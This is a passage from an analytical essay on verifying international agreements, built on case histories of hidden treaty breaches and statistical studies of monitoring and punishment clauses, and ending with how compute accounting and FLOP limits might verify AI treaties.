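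An inspection request could help sooner. Suppose B would refuse 80 per cent of the time if it had a plant and 20 per cent if it had only ordinary military secrets to protect. A refusal would raise A's confidence that B had a plant to about 86 per cent. A would still be unsure about the plant, but it could respond to the refusal itself, which it had observed. If B agreed and the inspectors, who would detect a plant half the time, found nothing, A's confidence would fall to about 16 per cent.

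A could put more pressure on B by giving notice of withdrawal at the same time. Under the Vienna Convention, a state can revoke such a notice before it takes effect. A could therefore offer to stay if B admitted inspectors within the three months, and use that time to negotiate how B could protect its legitimate secrets. But B, guilty or not, might begin preparing for the treaty to end.

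## Case histories: hidden breaches and what followed

Governments have often had to act on suspicions like state A's. In his 1961 article *After Detection—What?*, the American strategist Fred Iklé warned that they might do very little. He complained that arms control planners were working hard on how to detect violations but hardly at all on what would happen next. A government that expects to be caught may cheat anyway if it thinks the others will argue over the evidence, or accept it but not respond for fear of the consequences.

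Five breaches and one failed negotiation give some idea of how often Iklé was right.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but provides for no routine inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and secretly kept its programme going. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military site in Sverdlovsk, after maintenance workers failed to replace a filter in a vent. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) puts the number of deaths at 68 or more. *The 1979 Anthrax Leak* (Chas Bartolome, 2022) gives estimates from 64 to 300.

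Sverdlovsk was closed to foreigners, and the first public report came six months later, in a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt. After more detailed reports in early 1980, American analysts looked again at satellite images and intercepted signals from the previous spring. They found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around the compound, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city. They had held this evidence for months but had no reason to look for it until the rumours started.

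In October 1979 the CIA still considered the evidence insufficient to blame an illegal weapons store. During 1980 it came to find the circumstantial evidence compelling. The first public confrontation came in March 1980, and Moscow replied that the victims had eaten tainted meat.

Outsiders could not easily refute the Soviet explanation. Anthrax occurred naturally in the region, and vets had reported deaths among animals before doctors reported any among people. Even an escape from a laboratory would not have proved a breach, because the convention permits defensive research. The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to review the evidence, and he doubted the official American explanation. As late as 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet one.

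The American government had also damaged its own credibility by accusing Soviet allies of using a toxin known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia. Later investigations, some involving Meselson, found the charge unsubstantiated, and Wampler and Blanton think this probably strengthened his doubts about Sverdlovsk. A false alarm can therefore do harm beyond the mistaken punishment it causes, because it makes the next true alarm harder to believe. The models leave this out because their parties already know how reliable the signals are.

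Washington proposed confidential talks between medical specialists, consulted Britain and repeated the accusation through the 1980s. According to Scientific American's *Time to Worry about Anthrax Again*, Washington declined to make the formal complaint that the convention allows. That complaint would have gone to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Retaliation in kind was also unpromising. The United States had renounced its own germ weapons in 1969, and reviving them would have ended the ban for everyone while doing little harm to a country that had never stopped making them. Washington had also just restricted grain sales to punish the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, so it had fewer penalties left to threaten.

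The programme continued. Boris Yeltsin, who ran the region's Communist Party in 1979, later said that the head of the KGB had asked for the Sverdlovsk production facilities to be scrapped, but the work moved elsewhere. A new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could produce an estimated 300 tons of anthrax spores in 220 days, using a strain three times as lethal as the one at Sverdlovsk. The accident seems to have prompted this move, and the accusations did not reverse it.

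Outsiders learned the scale of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989. Ken Alibek, deputy director of the organisation that ran much of the programme, left for the United States in 1992. Their accounts showed that American accusations had been too mild. In February 1992, almost 13 years after the outbreak and soon after the Soviet Union collapsed, Yeltsin, now president of Russia, told President Bush that the accusations were true.

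Even access to the city did not settle how much anthrax had been released. Meselson's team visited in 1992 and 1993, examined tissue slides from the victims, and found that most had been downwind of Compound 19. The team concluded that the spores had come from there, but estimated the release at no more than a gram, which was consistent with defensive research. American weapons experts thought it must have been pounds. Alibek supported them, saying that the compound had produced anthrax on an industrial scale.

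### Whales missing from the Soviet returns

Under the whaling convention of 1946, members had to respect catch limits and report what they caught. Soviet factory ships worked far from land, so the other members had to rely on Moscow's figures. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales and left about 178,000 of them out of their reports. In the Antarctic, the fleets killed 48,721 humpbacks but reported only 2,710.

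The cheating began in 1948 and owed much to Soviet economic planning. Crews earned bonuses of 25 to 60 percent of their salaries for meeting production targets, and planners often set the next year's target at the level the fleet had just achieved. In 1966, one fleet caught 73 percent of its whales in violation of the rules and still missed its target.

Other whaling nations became suspicious early, mainly because they saw Soviet ships hunting out of season. A British whaler, H.K. Salvesen, tried and failed to organise a boycott of the whaling commission's 1954 meeting in Moscow. By the early 1960s the Soviet Union had four fleets in the Antarctic, though two could easily have taken its share of the catch. Humpback numbers off eastern Australia and New Zealand then collapsed within a few years, and shore whaling stations had to close.

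The reported data looked wrong too. As stocks declined, other countries' fleets caught fewer whales for the same effort, and the whales were shorter on average. The Soviet figures showed neither change. Scientists had marked humpbacks by firing small metal tags into them, and Soviet fleets returned two of these tags but reported that they came from a sperm whale and a fin whale. Sidney Holt, one of three experts assessing the stocks, recalled a Soviet captain advising him not to waste too much time on the Soviet data. The experts left most of it out of their analysis, but nobody made a formal accusation.

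Norwegian whaling companies and officials discussed Soviet cheating among themselves in 1960. They kept quiet at the International Whaling Commission because they feared that the Soviet Union would leave and make any agreement impossible. The whaling convention also had no procedure for reporting another member's violations. Some potential accusers may have preferred not to have one, since Japanese whalers were falsifying records too. Killing more whales in retaliation would also have hurt the countries that complied.

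The false reports also led the commission into a bad decision. In the North Pacific, Soviet fleets killed large numbers of undersized female sperm whales and recorded many of them as males. The commission concluded that whalers were taking too many males, and lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift some hunting to the smaller females, which the fleets had already depleted.

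In an internal report on the 1961–62 season, Soviet scientists wrote that 60 percent of the whales killed by Soviet fleets in the Antarctic were taken illegally, and that international observers would end these catches. Norway had first proposed observers in 1954. The Soviet Union raised one objection after another, at one point insisting that observers on its ships come only from communist countries, and the scheme did not start until 1972.

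In the last Antarctic season before observers arrived, Soviet fleets killed more than twice their quota of the large baleen whales, as well as 11,221 sperm whales. The large illegal catches stopped after the observers arrived. But whales were also becoming scarce and some of the ships were old, so the observers may not have been the only reason.

Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell (2011), in *Soviet illegal whaling*, found that some illegal Soviet catches continued even with observers on board. The Soviet Union and Japan placed observers on each other's whaling ships. At least some of the Japanese observers knew about the illegal catches, at a time when Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Observers from a country with no whaling industry would have had less reason to ignore the violations. Most of the world learned about the illegal catches only in 1994, when the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov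 published an account.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, but its agreement to admit inspectors took effect only in April 1992. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes what they found. In May 1992 North Korea declared some plutonium, which it said it had separated from spent reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the leftover waste. The make-up of plutonium depends on how long the fuel has been in the reactor, and a single operation should leave waste that matches its product. By July it was clear that the plutonium matched neither the fuel's declared history nor the waste.

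The IAEA regarded errors in such declarations as common and normally resolved them by asking questions. In this case, the answers did not help. There might be undeclared plutonium, and the inspectors could not tell whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

A second sign came from American satellites. According to a United Nations account, the images showed two structures of the kind used to store nuclear waste. North Korea had not declared them and had disguised them with planted trees and other camouflage. Samples from the waste might have shown how much plutonium the country had made. North Korea refused to let inspectors take any, partly because the sites were military and partly because the agency was using information from a third party. The agency replied that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites. The images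 alone would have been much easier to dismiss as American propaganda.

The International Atomic Energy Agency requested a special inspection in February 1993, and North Korea announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April, nine months after the first discrepancies, the agency's board found North Korea in non-compliance and referred the matter to the Security Council. The board based its finding on the refusal of access. It said the agency could not rule out that North Korea had diverted plutonium, but did not claim that it had.

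In May the Security Council called on North Korea to comply. In June North Korea suspended its withdrawal, but it admitted inspectors only for limited tasks. A year later it hurriedly unloaded the fuel from its reactor in a way that kept the inspectors from working out how much plutonium it could have made earlier. The agency cut off most technical aid, and North Korea gave up its membership in the agency. Washington began seeking UN sanctions.

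Former President Jimmy Carter's visit to North Korea in June 1994 calmed the crisis, and a deal called the Agreed Framework followed in October. North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its plutonium facilities, and the United States would arrange for it to receive two modern power reactors. The threat of sanctions may have helped bring about the freeze, but the offer of reactors also helped, so other governments could have concluded that cheating is rewarded.

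The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) describes how the deal broke down. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. The consortium building the reactors suspended the deal's fuel oil shipments to North Korea from December. North Korea responded by lifting the freeze, and by the end of December it had cut the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and ordered its inspectors to leave.

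Suspending the oil was a standard reciprocal response, but it put at risk the one part of North Korea's conduct that outsiders could check. Inspectors had been able to see that the plutonium facilities were idle, while the extent of the uranium programme was uncertain. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Ignoring the uranium programme might have been worse, but the case shows why parties may want a penalty that does not endanger existing inspections.

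### A missile tested in two ways

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Missile tests are hard to hide completely, so Russia concealed its breach by making each test look lawful. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft, and it did not restrict missiles with ranges below 500 kilometres. Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, said in late 2018 that Russia had tested one missile, the 9M729, from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. Together these tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a prohibited range.

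The American case therefore depended on showing that both sets of tests used the same missile. The Diplomat (2018) suggests that this would have required advanced methods, such as intercepting the data a missile transmits in flight. Explaining the evidence would have revealed to Russia what the United States could intercept.

Coats dated the first tests to the late 2000s. The United States made its accusation public in 2014 but gave few details. It did not name the missile until 2017, and Coats gave his explanation in 2018. Russia denied the accusation. The director of an independent research project on Russian nuclear forces told VOA that the American evidence could only be indirect, since Russia had never tested the mobile version to a forbidden range. Russia also claimed that American missile defence sites in Europe could launch offensive missiles, a claim that the Carnegie Endowment (2019),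 an American research institute, called false.

The political scientists Carnegie and Carson (2019) argue in *The Disclosure Dilemma* that states often want to reveal intelligence about a violation but fear exposing how they got it. In an early draft of their book *Secrets in Global Governance*, they write that disclosure can help incriminate the violator, but also lets the violator and others adapt, for instance by changing how they communicate or by finding and punishing an informant. In 1978 the United States had clear indications that Pakistan was misleading it about a secret nuclear weapons programme. American officials recognised that publicity would help other countries act against Pakistan, but they kept the evidence to themselves.

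Publicly exposing a breach can help end it but also teach the violator to hide better. In 1962 President Kennedy's administration published photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which built support for his demand that Moscow remove them. Carnegie and Carson cite complaints about the disclosure in internal memos from the following year, including a prediction that the Soviets would now know "exactly what mistakes to avoid in the future." Disclosure does little harm in a few situations, such as when the violator already knows how it is being watched or lacks the resources to hide its activities better.

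One proposed solution is an international organisation that can keep secrets. A state shows its evidence to the organisation, which checks it and acts on it without publishing the sensitive details. The satellite images of North Korea were handled roughly this way, because the IAEA could compare them with its own samples and ask to visit the sites. The INF Treaty had no such organisation, and its inspections had ended in 2001. The United States instead showed some of its evidence to allies. The Dutch government said it had independently confirmed the violation, and German intelligence found the evidence convincing. This helped persuade NATO members, though as US allies they were hardly neutral.

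Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that a secretive organisation also has drawbacks, because states with good intelligence can choose which violations to report and so influence what it does. North Korea exploited this by accusing the IAEA of joining a hostile country's plot. An organisation is less vulnerable to that accusation if it can confirm a tip with its own evidence, as the IAEA could with its plutonium samples.

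In 2017 Washington restricted exports to two Russian companies involved with the missile, but the penalties did not change Russia's conduct. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* records that Russia went on to deploy several battalions of the missile. The United States gave notice in February 2019 and withdrew from the treaty in August. Within weeks it tested a ground-launched missile that flew farther than the treaty had allowed.

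The American withdrawal looks like the permanent punishment in the simplest models, but President Trump had also complained that the treaty left China free to build the missiles it banned. If American leaders wanted to leave anyway, the withdrawal is poor evidence of how governments respond to cheating. Russia may also have minded the punishment less than the theory assumes, because the treaty did not bind some of its neighbours.

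### A banned gas in the air

Manufacturers once used CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, to make insulating foam. The Montreal Protocol has banned nearly all production of the gas since 2010. Old foam still leaks it, and it lasts for decades in the atmosphere, so scientists expected its concentration to fall slowly and steadily.

In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012, and estimated that emissions had risen by about a quarter. Leaks from old buildings or changes in air circulation might have explained part of this, but the team thought that someone was probably producing the gas again. Its measurements suggested only that the source was somewhere in eastern Asia.

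Within months, campaigners and journalists had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Monitoring in other parts of the world was too sparse to show where the rest came from.

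China's government inspected foam factories and acted against illegal producers. In 2021 two further studies reported that emissions had fallen sharply, globally and from eastern China, and that by 2019 the global total was close to its level before the increase. The timing suggests that exposure of the breach and the Chinese crackdown brought emissions down, although outsiders could not see exactly which factories had stopped.

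The scientists had no sources to protect, so they could publish their measurements and methods, and other teams could check them with separate instruments. The evidence took about five years to appear, but it was much harder to dispute than the American case against Russia.

The violators also seem to have been companies saving money, and there is little evidence that the Chinese government ordered the production. The government had little to gain by protecting them and some reputation to lose, so it acted without anyone retaliating. This fits Chayes and Chayes's view that many breaches come from a lack of control. Public air measurements might have achieved much less if the government had wanted the gas for itself.

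### The tests left out of the 1963 treaty

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed how many suspicious events inspectors could visit. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article on lessons from arms control for AI.

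The difference between three and seven visits a year could have mattered. Suppose that 70 tremors a year looked suspicious, that five of them were secret tests, and that inspectors picked sites at random. Seven visits would have had a 42 percent chance of reaching at least one test, and three visits only 20 percent. Inspectors would have improved those chances by concentrating on the most suspicious tremors, and a cheat could have reduced them by testing only once.

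Daley explains that neither number came from a technical calculation of this kind. Each reflected a political judgement about how much uncertainty a government could accept, and inspections also created opportunities for spying. Opponents of a ban could always describe a way to evade it, such as muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but nobody knew how practical it would be. Opponents made the most pessimistic assumptions and argued that any remaining chance of cheating was unacceptable, while supporters stressed how difficult such a test would be and what a cheat would lose if caught.

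The two governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. They eventually gave up on banning underground tests. The treaty they signed with Britain that August banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where each side could detect the other's explosions without visiting its territory. Both went on testing underground, the Soviet Union until 1990 and the United States until 1992.

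Better instruments might have made a wider ban possible sooner. An international group of scientists later spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect underground explosions, which negotiators used in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996.

### Two gaps in the record

None of the five breaches clearly ended because another party retaliated.

| Case | What was hidden | First outside sign | How long before others knew | What others did | Whether conduct changed |
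|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | A weapons programme | Émigré reports of an outbreak | 6 months to the first report, 13 years to the admission | Accused Moscow, but made no formal complaint | No, the work moved and continued until the Soviet collapse or later |
| Soviet whaling | About 180,000 catches | Ships hunting out of season | A few years to suspicion, 46 to full disclosure | Complained privately, and eventually agreed on observers | Large illegal catches stopped when observers arrived in 1972 |
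| North Korea | Probably undeclared plutonium | Samples that contradicted its declaration | About 2 months after the declaration | Referred it to the Security Council, then offered a deal | Plutonium production froze from 1994 to 2002, then resumed |
| INF Treaty | The range of a mobile missile | Secret intelligence on flight tests | About 5 years to the public accusation | Restricted exports, then withdrew | No, Russia deployed the missile |
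| CFC-11 | Illegal production of a gas | Measurements of the air | About 5 years | Published the evidence and traced the source | Yes, emissions fell by 2019 |
| 1963 test ban | Nothing, since underground tests stayed legal | None | Does not apply | Left underground tests out of the treaty | No, both sides went on testing underground |

The table cannot include breaches that nobody discovered. Outsiders learned the full extent of the Soviet whaling and weapons programmes only after the Soviet Union collapsed. If it had survived, scientists might still be arguing about whether tainted meat caused the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk. Suppose ten careless and ten careful governments cheat, and outsiders discover eight of the careless ones but only one of the careful ones. Historians who studied those nine cases might wrongly conclude that hidden breaches usually leave plenty of clues.

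These five cases also make retaliation look weaker than it is, because deterrence had already failed in all of them. A government that considers cheating but decides against it for fear of punishment usually leaves no case to study, so these cases cannot show how often deterrence succeeds.

States also choose which duties to accept, and they often avoid those they cannot check. The 1963 treaty is a clear example, and if Coe and Vaynman are right, the same problem probably kept many other agreements from being signed at all. When states accept a duty they cannot check, they may believe they have little to lose if others cheat. The United States had already decided it could do without germ weapons before it signed the 1972 convention. Its mild response to Sverdlovsk is therefore weak evidence of how it would respond to a hidden breach it considered a serious threat.

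## Statistical studies of treaties and compliance

A handful of cases can show how governments hid a breach and how others responded, but not how typical these events were. To find out, political scientists have compared large numbers of treaties, wars and countries. Some count the provisions in treaty texts, which anyone can check. Others measure how governments behave afterwards, but their data, like the case histories, leave out breaches that nobody noticed.

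### Monitoring and punishment clauses

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty register. One team of coders recorded what each text contained. A separate team studied each agreement's background and judged what problems the parties faced, including whether they would be tempted to cheat and whether they could see each other's conduct.

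Koremenos and Raustiala (2010), in *Information & International Agreements*, studied monitoring in an almost identical sample of 235 agreements and found that 134 had some system for it. After controlling for an agreement's subject and number of members, they estimated that difficulty in observing conduct raised the chance of a monitoring system from 44 to 92 percent. They found no detectable effect from incentives to cheat. They called these results very preliminary, but Koremenos (2016), in the chapter *Monitoring provisions* of *The Continent of International Law*, also concludes that monitoring is especially likely when states are unsure how others are behaving.

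Koremenos (2013), in *What's left out and why?*, found punishment clauses in 77 agreements, about a third of the sample. A temptation to cheat raised the likelihood of a punishment clause by 29 percentage points on average. Difficulty in observing conduct raised it by 14 points, but this result could have been due to chance. The largest increase, 43 points, came when a government might later want to break its own promise, for example by nationalising foreign companies it had invited to invest.

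| Subject | Agreements with monitoring | Agreements with a punishment clause |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 58% | 46% |
| Environment | 49% | 9% |
| Human rights | 57% | 44% |
| Security | 62% | 17% |

Drafters of treaties about hidden conduct seem to try to improve the signal, although they might be expected to rely more on punishment clauses because a worse signal requires longer punishment in the trigger-strategy model.

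Much of this monitoring may be weak, however. Three quarters of the economic and human rights agreements in which members report on themselves do not specify who checks the reports. On-site inspections are common only in security. They appear in 83 percent of the security agreements that collect compliance data, compared with 16 percent of the human rights agreements and none of the economic ones. Investment treaties can often do without regular checks because a foreign investor knows when a government has seized its factory. Of the investment treaties that provide for monitoring, 93 percent start it only after somebody complains.

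The presence of a punishment clause is also a poor guide to how credible the threat of punishment is. Koremenos counts a right to complain to the UN Security Council as a punishment clause, so by her count the Biological Weapons Convention has one, although the Soviet veto made it nearly useless after Sverdlovsk. She treats the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as having none, yet North Korea's breach of its safeguards duties reached the Security Council.

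Chayes and Chayes thought helping states comply usually works better than threatening them. In a 2012 draft of *What's Left Out and Why?*, Koremenos found that only six of the 234 agreements provided such help, and three of those also had punishment clauses. Governments may provide help through separate aid agreements, which this count would not include.

Koremenos also found 13 agreements that lacked a punishment clause although her model predicted one. She suggests that the parties often left the threat unwritten to keep their options open, and reports evidence of some enforcement in five cases and a clear failure of cooperation in one. She adds that a lack of visible punishment could mean that an unwritten threat is working. This is possible, but if both punishment and its absence count as support, the evidence cannot disprove her explanation.

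### Treaties that never came into force

The sample includes only agreements that states concluded, which could make monitoring look easier to arrange than it is. Suppose states consider 100 agreements about conduct that is hard to observe. They find acceptable inspections for 45 and sign those, sign four more without inspections, and abandon the other 51. A researcher who looked only at the signed agreements would find inspections in 92 percent of them, even though states had found acceptable inspections for only 45 of the 100 they considered.

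Koremenos acknowledges the problem but argues that, for many questions, existing agreements are the ones that matter. That is reasonable for a study of how governments write treaties, though less reassuring for a government that wants to know whether a treaty on a new subject is possible.

The 2010 monitoring model also correctly predicted whether an agreement had monitoring only about 60 percent of the time. Guessing that every agreement had monitoring would have been right 57 percent of the time. Difficulty in observing conduct may matter a great deal where it arises, but it explains little of the overall variation in whether agreements have monitoring.

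### Who sends the inspectors

When monitoring involves inspections, a rival's inspectors may bring home evidence that nobody else can check, while an international body can give all members the same findings. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) compares these arrangements using a database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University, which covers 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015.

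In two-party treaties, the parties inspected each other 95 percent of the time. For example, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched the trucks leaving it. International bodies did the inspecting 4.9 percent of the time in two-party treaties and 47.4 percent of the time in treaties with more members. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that hundreds of mutual inspections would be hard to coordinate, and that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

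The 95 percent probably refers to inspection mechanisms rather than treaties, since two mechanisms out of 41 would give 4.9 percent, but no whole number of treaties out of 33 or fewer would. If so, a treaty with many kinds of inspection would count many times. Several of the best-known two-party treaties were between Washington and Moscow, so the pattern may also partly reflect how the superpowers dealt with each other.

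The database also contains ten clauses that forbid interfering with another state's satellites or similar surveillance, and seven that forbid concealment. All 17 are in two-party treaties. International inspectors use remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, eight or nine times as often as inspectors sent by the parties do.

These figures describe how states arranged inspections and do not measure how many breaches the inspectors found. Andersson Sundén and colleagues nevertheless draw on the history of unused challenge inspections to propose that an AI treaty let unusual computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so no government would have to accuse another.

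### Soldiers who break the rules

War is a severe test of reciprocity because the parties have no friendly relations left to threaten to end. Morrow (2007), in *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?*, studied how well warring states followed the treaties that limit their conduct. He found that reciprocity was stronger when both sides had ratified the relevant treaty. Democracies complied more if they had ratified, but ratification made no difference to other states' behaviour.

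Average compliance was lower on issues that gave individuals more opportunity to commit violations. Morrow (2009), in *The Laws of War as an International Institution*, writes that states have generally respected the limits on chemical weapons but generally violated those on attacking civilians. The rules on prisoners of war have worked in some conflicts and failed in others.

The theory of imperfect signals offers one explanation. An army can hardly launch a large gas attack without orders, so an attack is strong evidence that its leaders ordered it. The killing of a prisoner is weaker evidence, because one angry soldier may have acted alone. Suppose that reports of murdered prisoners come from 30 percent of battles when an army tries to prevent such killings and from 60 percent when it permits them. The reports are then only twice as likely when the army is cheating. With the temptation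 of 0.5 used earlier, false alarms would destroy half the value of an agreement enforced by mutual retaliation.

But armies may comply less because they cannot control every soldier on issues where individuals can commit violations. The ranking of average compliance fits both this explanation and weaker reciprocity, so it does not show that reciprocity is weaker. Showing that would require evidence that one side's conduct depends less on the other's when individuals can commit the violations. According to the New Rambler Review's *Gaming the Laws of War*, Morrow predicted lower compliance both where control is decentralised and where monitoring is difficult, but the two often go together.

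Both sides may behave alike for reasons other than retaliation. A desperate war could make both armies more brutal, and governments that already intend to obey the rules may be more likely to ratify them. Morrow treats ratification by a democracy as a signal of its intentions. His later book, *Order within anarchy*, reports that violations tend to occur early in wars. Retaliation might make these violations spread, but some governments may also have intended to break the rules from the start.

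The record of violations also depends on who investigates. On 15 August 1945, after the Emperor announced Japan's surrender, officers at Fukuoka beheaded 17 captured American airmen. The killings are well documented because the victors put the officers on trial. Crimes by the winning side may be less well documented, which would make its compliance look better than it was.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher controls what people learn about the enemy. Chilton's *The Laws of War and Public Opinion* used a survey experiment to test whether public opinion creates pressure to obey the laws of war. The results give qualified support to the idea that democracies comply when they expect the other side to do the same. However, public opinion is only one influence on a government, and survey respondents are not facing combat.

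### Lower tariffs and less visible barriers

Researchers can use trade data to look for breaches that governments have hidden. In *Optimal Obfuscation* (2006), the political scientist Daniel Kono compared 75 countries in the 1990s. More democratic countries had lower tariffs but higher non-tariff barriers such as quotas. The difference was larger still for barriers based on product quality, such as technical standards and health rules.

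Kono argues that voters notice a tariff more easily than a technical standard. An elected government that wants to protect an industry can therefore cut tariffs and use less obvious barriers instead. If so, a treaty that limits only tariffs will achieve less than one would expect from the tariff figures.

The comparison supports this account but does not prove it, because Kono compared different countries rather than following the same governments before and after they cut tariffs. Voters in democracies may also demand stricter rules on food or cars simply for safety. Controlling for wealth and similar differences helps, but cannot show why a government adopted a particular rule.

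Researchers usually measure these barriers by the share of imports that some recorded rule covers, so a rule that keeps out dangerous toys counts the same as one that keeps out foreign toys. A country that publishes its rules can look more protectionist than one whose customs officers quietly delay shipments. Barriers that voters overlook may also be obvious to foreign exporters, who can complain to their own governments. Kono's findings are therefore better evidence that governments hide protection from voters than that they can hide it from treaty partners.

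### Human rights without retaliation

Human rights treaties are useful for testing whether other forces can replace reciprocity, because the threat of retaliation in kind usually gives governments almost no reason to comply. Koremenos and Raustiala discuss one exception, a convention on accident compensation for foreign workers, under which each government wants its own citizens treated well abroad. Outsiders can read a country's compensation law but cannot easily see whether officials apply it. The main treaty on civil and political rights is just as hard to monitor but lacks this mutual interest.

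In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the lawyer Oona Hathaway compared 166 countries over nearly forty years, using measures of genocide, torture, unfair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Breaches were common, and countries that had ratified a treaty often had worse records than she would otherwise have expected. She suggested that ratification can relieve pressure on a government by letting it express support for rights without changing its conduct.

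Ratification may not have caused the worse records. Governments facing criticism for abuses might ratify to quiet it, so countries that join could already differ from those that do not. A treaty may also draw in observers who uncover more of the abuses that occur. Suppose 100 people are tortured in the year before a country ratifies, and outsiders learn of 30 cases. If torture then falls to 80 cases but better monitoring uncovers half of them, recorded cases rise to 40 even though torture has fallen by a fifth.

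A treaty can also appear to reduce torture when it has not. If there are still 100 cases but the government hides them better, so that outsiders discover 20 instead of 30, recorded torture falls by a third. Researchers can therefore learn little from a change in recorded breaches unless they know how the detection rate changed.

Records of seized contraband are also an unreliable measure of compliance. *A strategic theory of effective monitoring arrangements for international institutions* cites an estimate that Italian customs seized 7,400 tons of illegal hazardous waste exports in 2011. A larger figure the next year could mean more smuggling or better customs work. Smugglers also bribe or blackmail inspectors, so there may be more smuggling when seizures are low than when they are high.

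In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved over Time* (2014), Christopher Fariss argued that human rights monitors had come to look harder for abuses and to count more acts as abuse. After he adjusted for this, the data showed that respect for human rights had improved and was higher in countries that had ratified the UN Convention against Torture. His adjustment depends on which records he assumed had kept a constant standard. Even so, it shows that a reasonable change in the measure can reverse the apparent relationship between a treaty and compliance.

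Beth Simmons, in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), found that treaties could improve conduct, especially in countries that were partly democratic or in transition. Citizens there had something to gain from a treaty and some freedom to demand it. As Koremenos's draft explains, Simmons argues that a treaty can help local groups agree on priorities, give them new grounds to sue and strengthen their bargaining position with the government. Stable democracies had less to improve, and harsh dictatorships could silence the groups and ignore the courts.

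Countries moving towards democracy might also ratify treaties and improve their conduct for the same domestic reasons. Simmons tried to isolate the effect of ratification by using factors that should influence whether a country joins but not how it behaves afterwards, such as how hard its constitution makes it to ratify treaties. The estimates depend on that assumption, which could fail if, for example, countries with many legal checks on ratification also have stronger checks on their police.

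If Simmons is right, domestic groups can sometimes punish their own government for breaches when foreign states cannot, because they live where the breaches happen. But they have to know about a breach, care about it and be able to act. Employees of a secret laboratory may know about a breach, but they may support the project or face prison for exposing it.

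## What compute accounts can show

Several proposed agreements on AI involve compute accounting, in which states declare their chips and explain what the chips have been used for, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires them to account for plutonium.

### Why count computing power?

AI developers also need data, algorithms, electricity and skilled staff. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, compares these resources. Data and algorithms take up very little space, so inspectors would struggle to track them. Electricity has many other uses. AI chips are relatively specialised, and a large project needs thousands of them, so inspectors can count them without prying into much else.

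Fewer than 20 factories make cutting-edge AI chips, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Parties to a treaty could track new chips from these factories to the data centres that use them. Finding the millions of chips that companies have already sold would be harder.

Most of these proposals would limit how much computation a developer may use to train one model, measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations by a computer. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which would ban training above a set limit. The limit is 10²⁴ FLOP in one proposal, 10²⁵ in another and 10²⁷ in the other two. The highest limit is a thousand times the lowest, so inspectors would have very different tasks depending on the proposal.

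### Adding up the account

The basic account is

chips × top speed × utilisation × time = declared work + unexplained remainder.

Suppose a state declares 100,000 H100-equivalents, the computing capacity of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each with a top speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40 percent utilisation, meaning that the chips achieve 40 percent of their top speed in practice, they do about 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days. If inspectors can measure this total only to within 5 percent, they could miss about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of undeclared work. That is five times the lowest proposed limit, half of the middle one and 0.5 percent of the highest.

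| Proposed limit | How long a 5 percent error takes to hide that much work | Largest error that rules out a breach over a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 days | 0.08% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 58 days | 0.8% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 16 years | 79% |

The 5 percent is only an illustration, but the table shows that the precision needed depends heavily on the limit. If this state complied fully, it could clear itself with crude measurements under a limit of 10²⁷, but would need extremely precise ones under a limit of 10²⁴.

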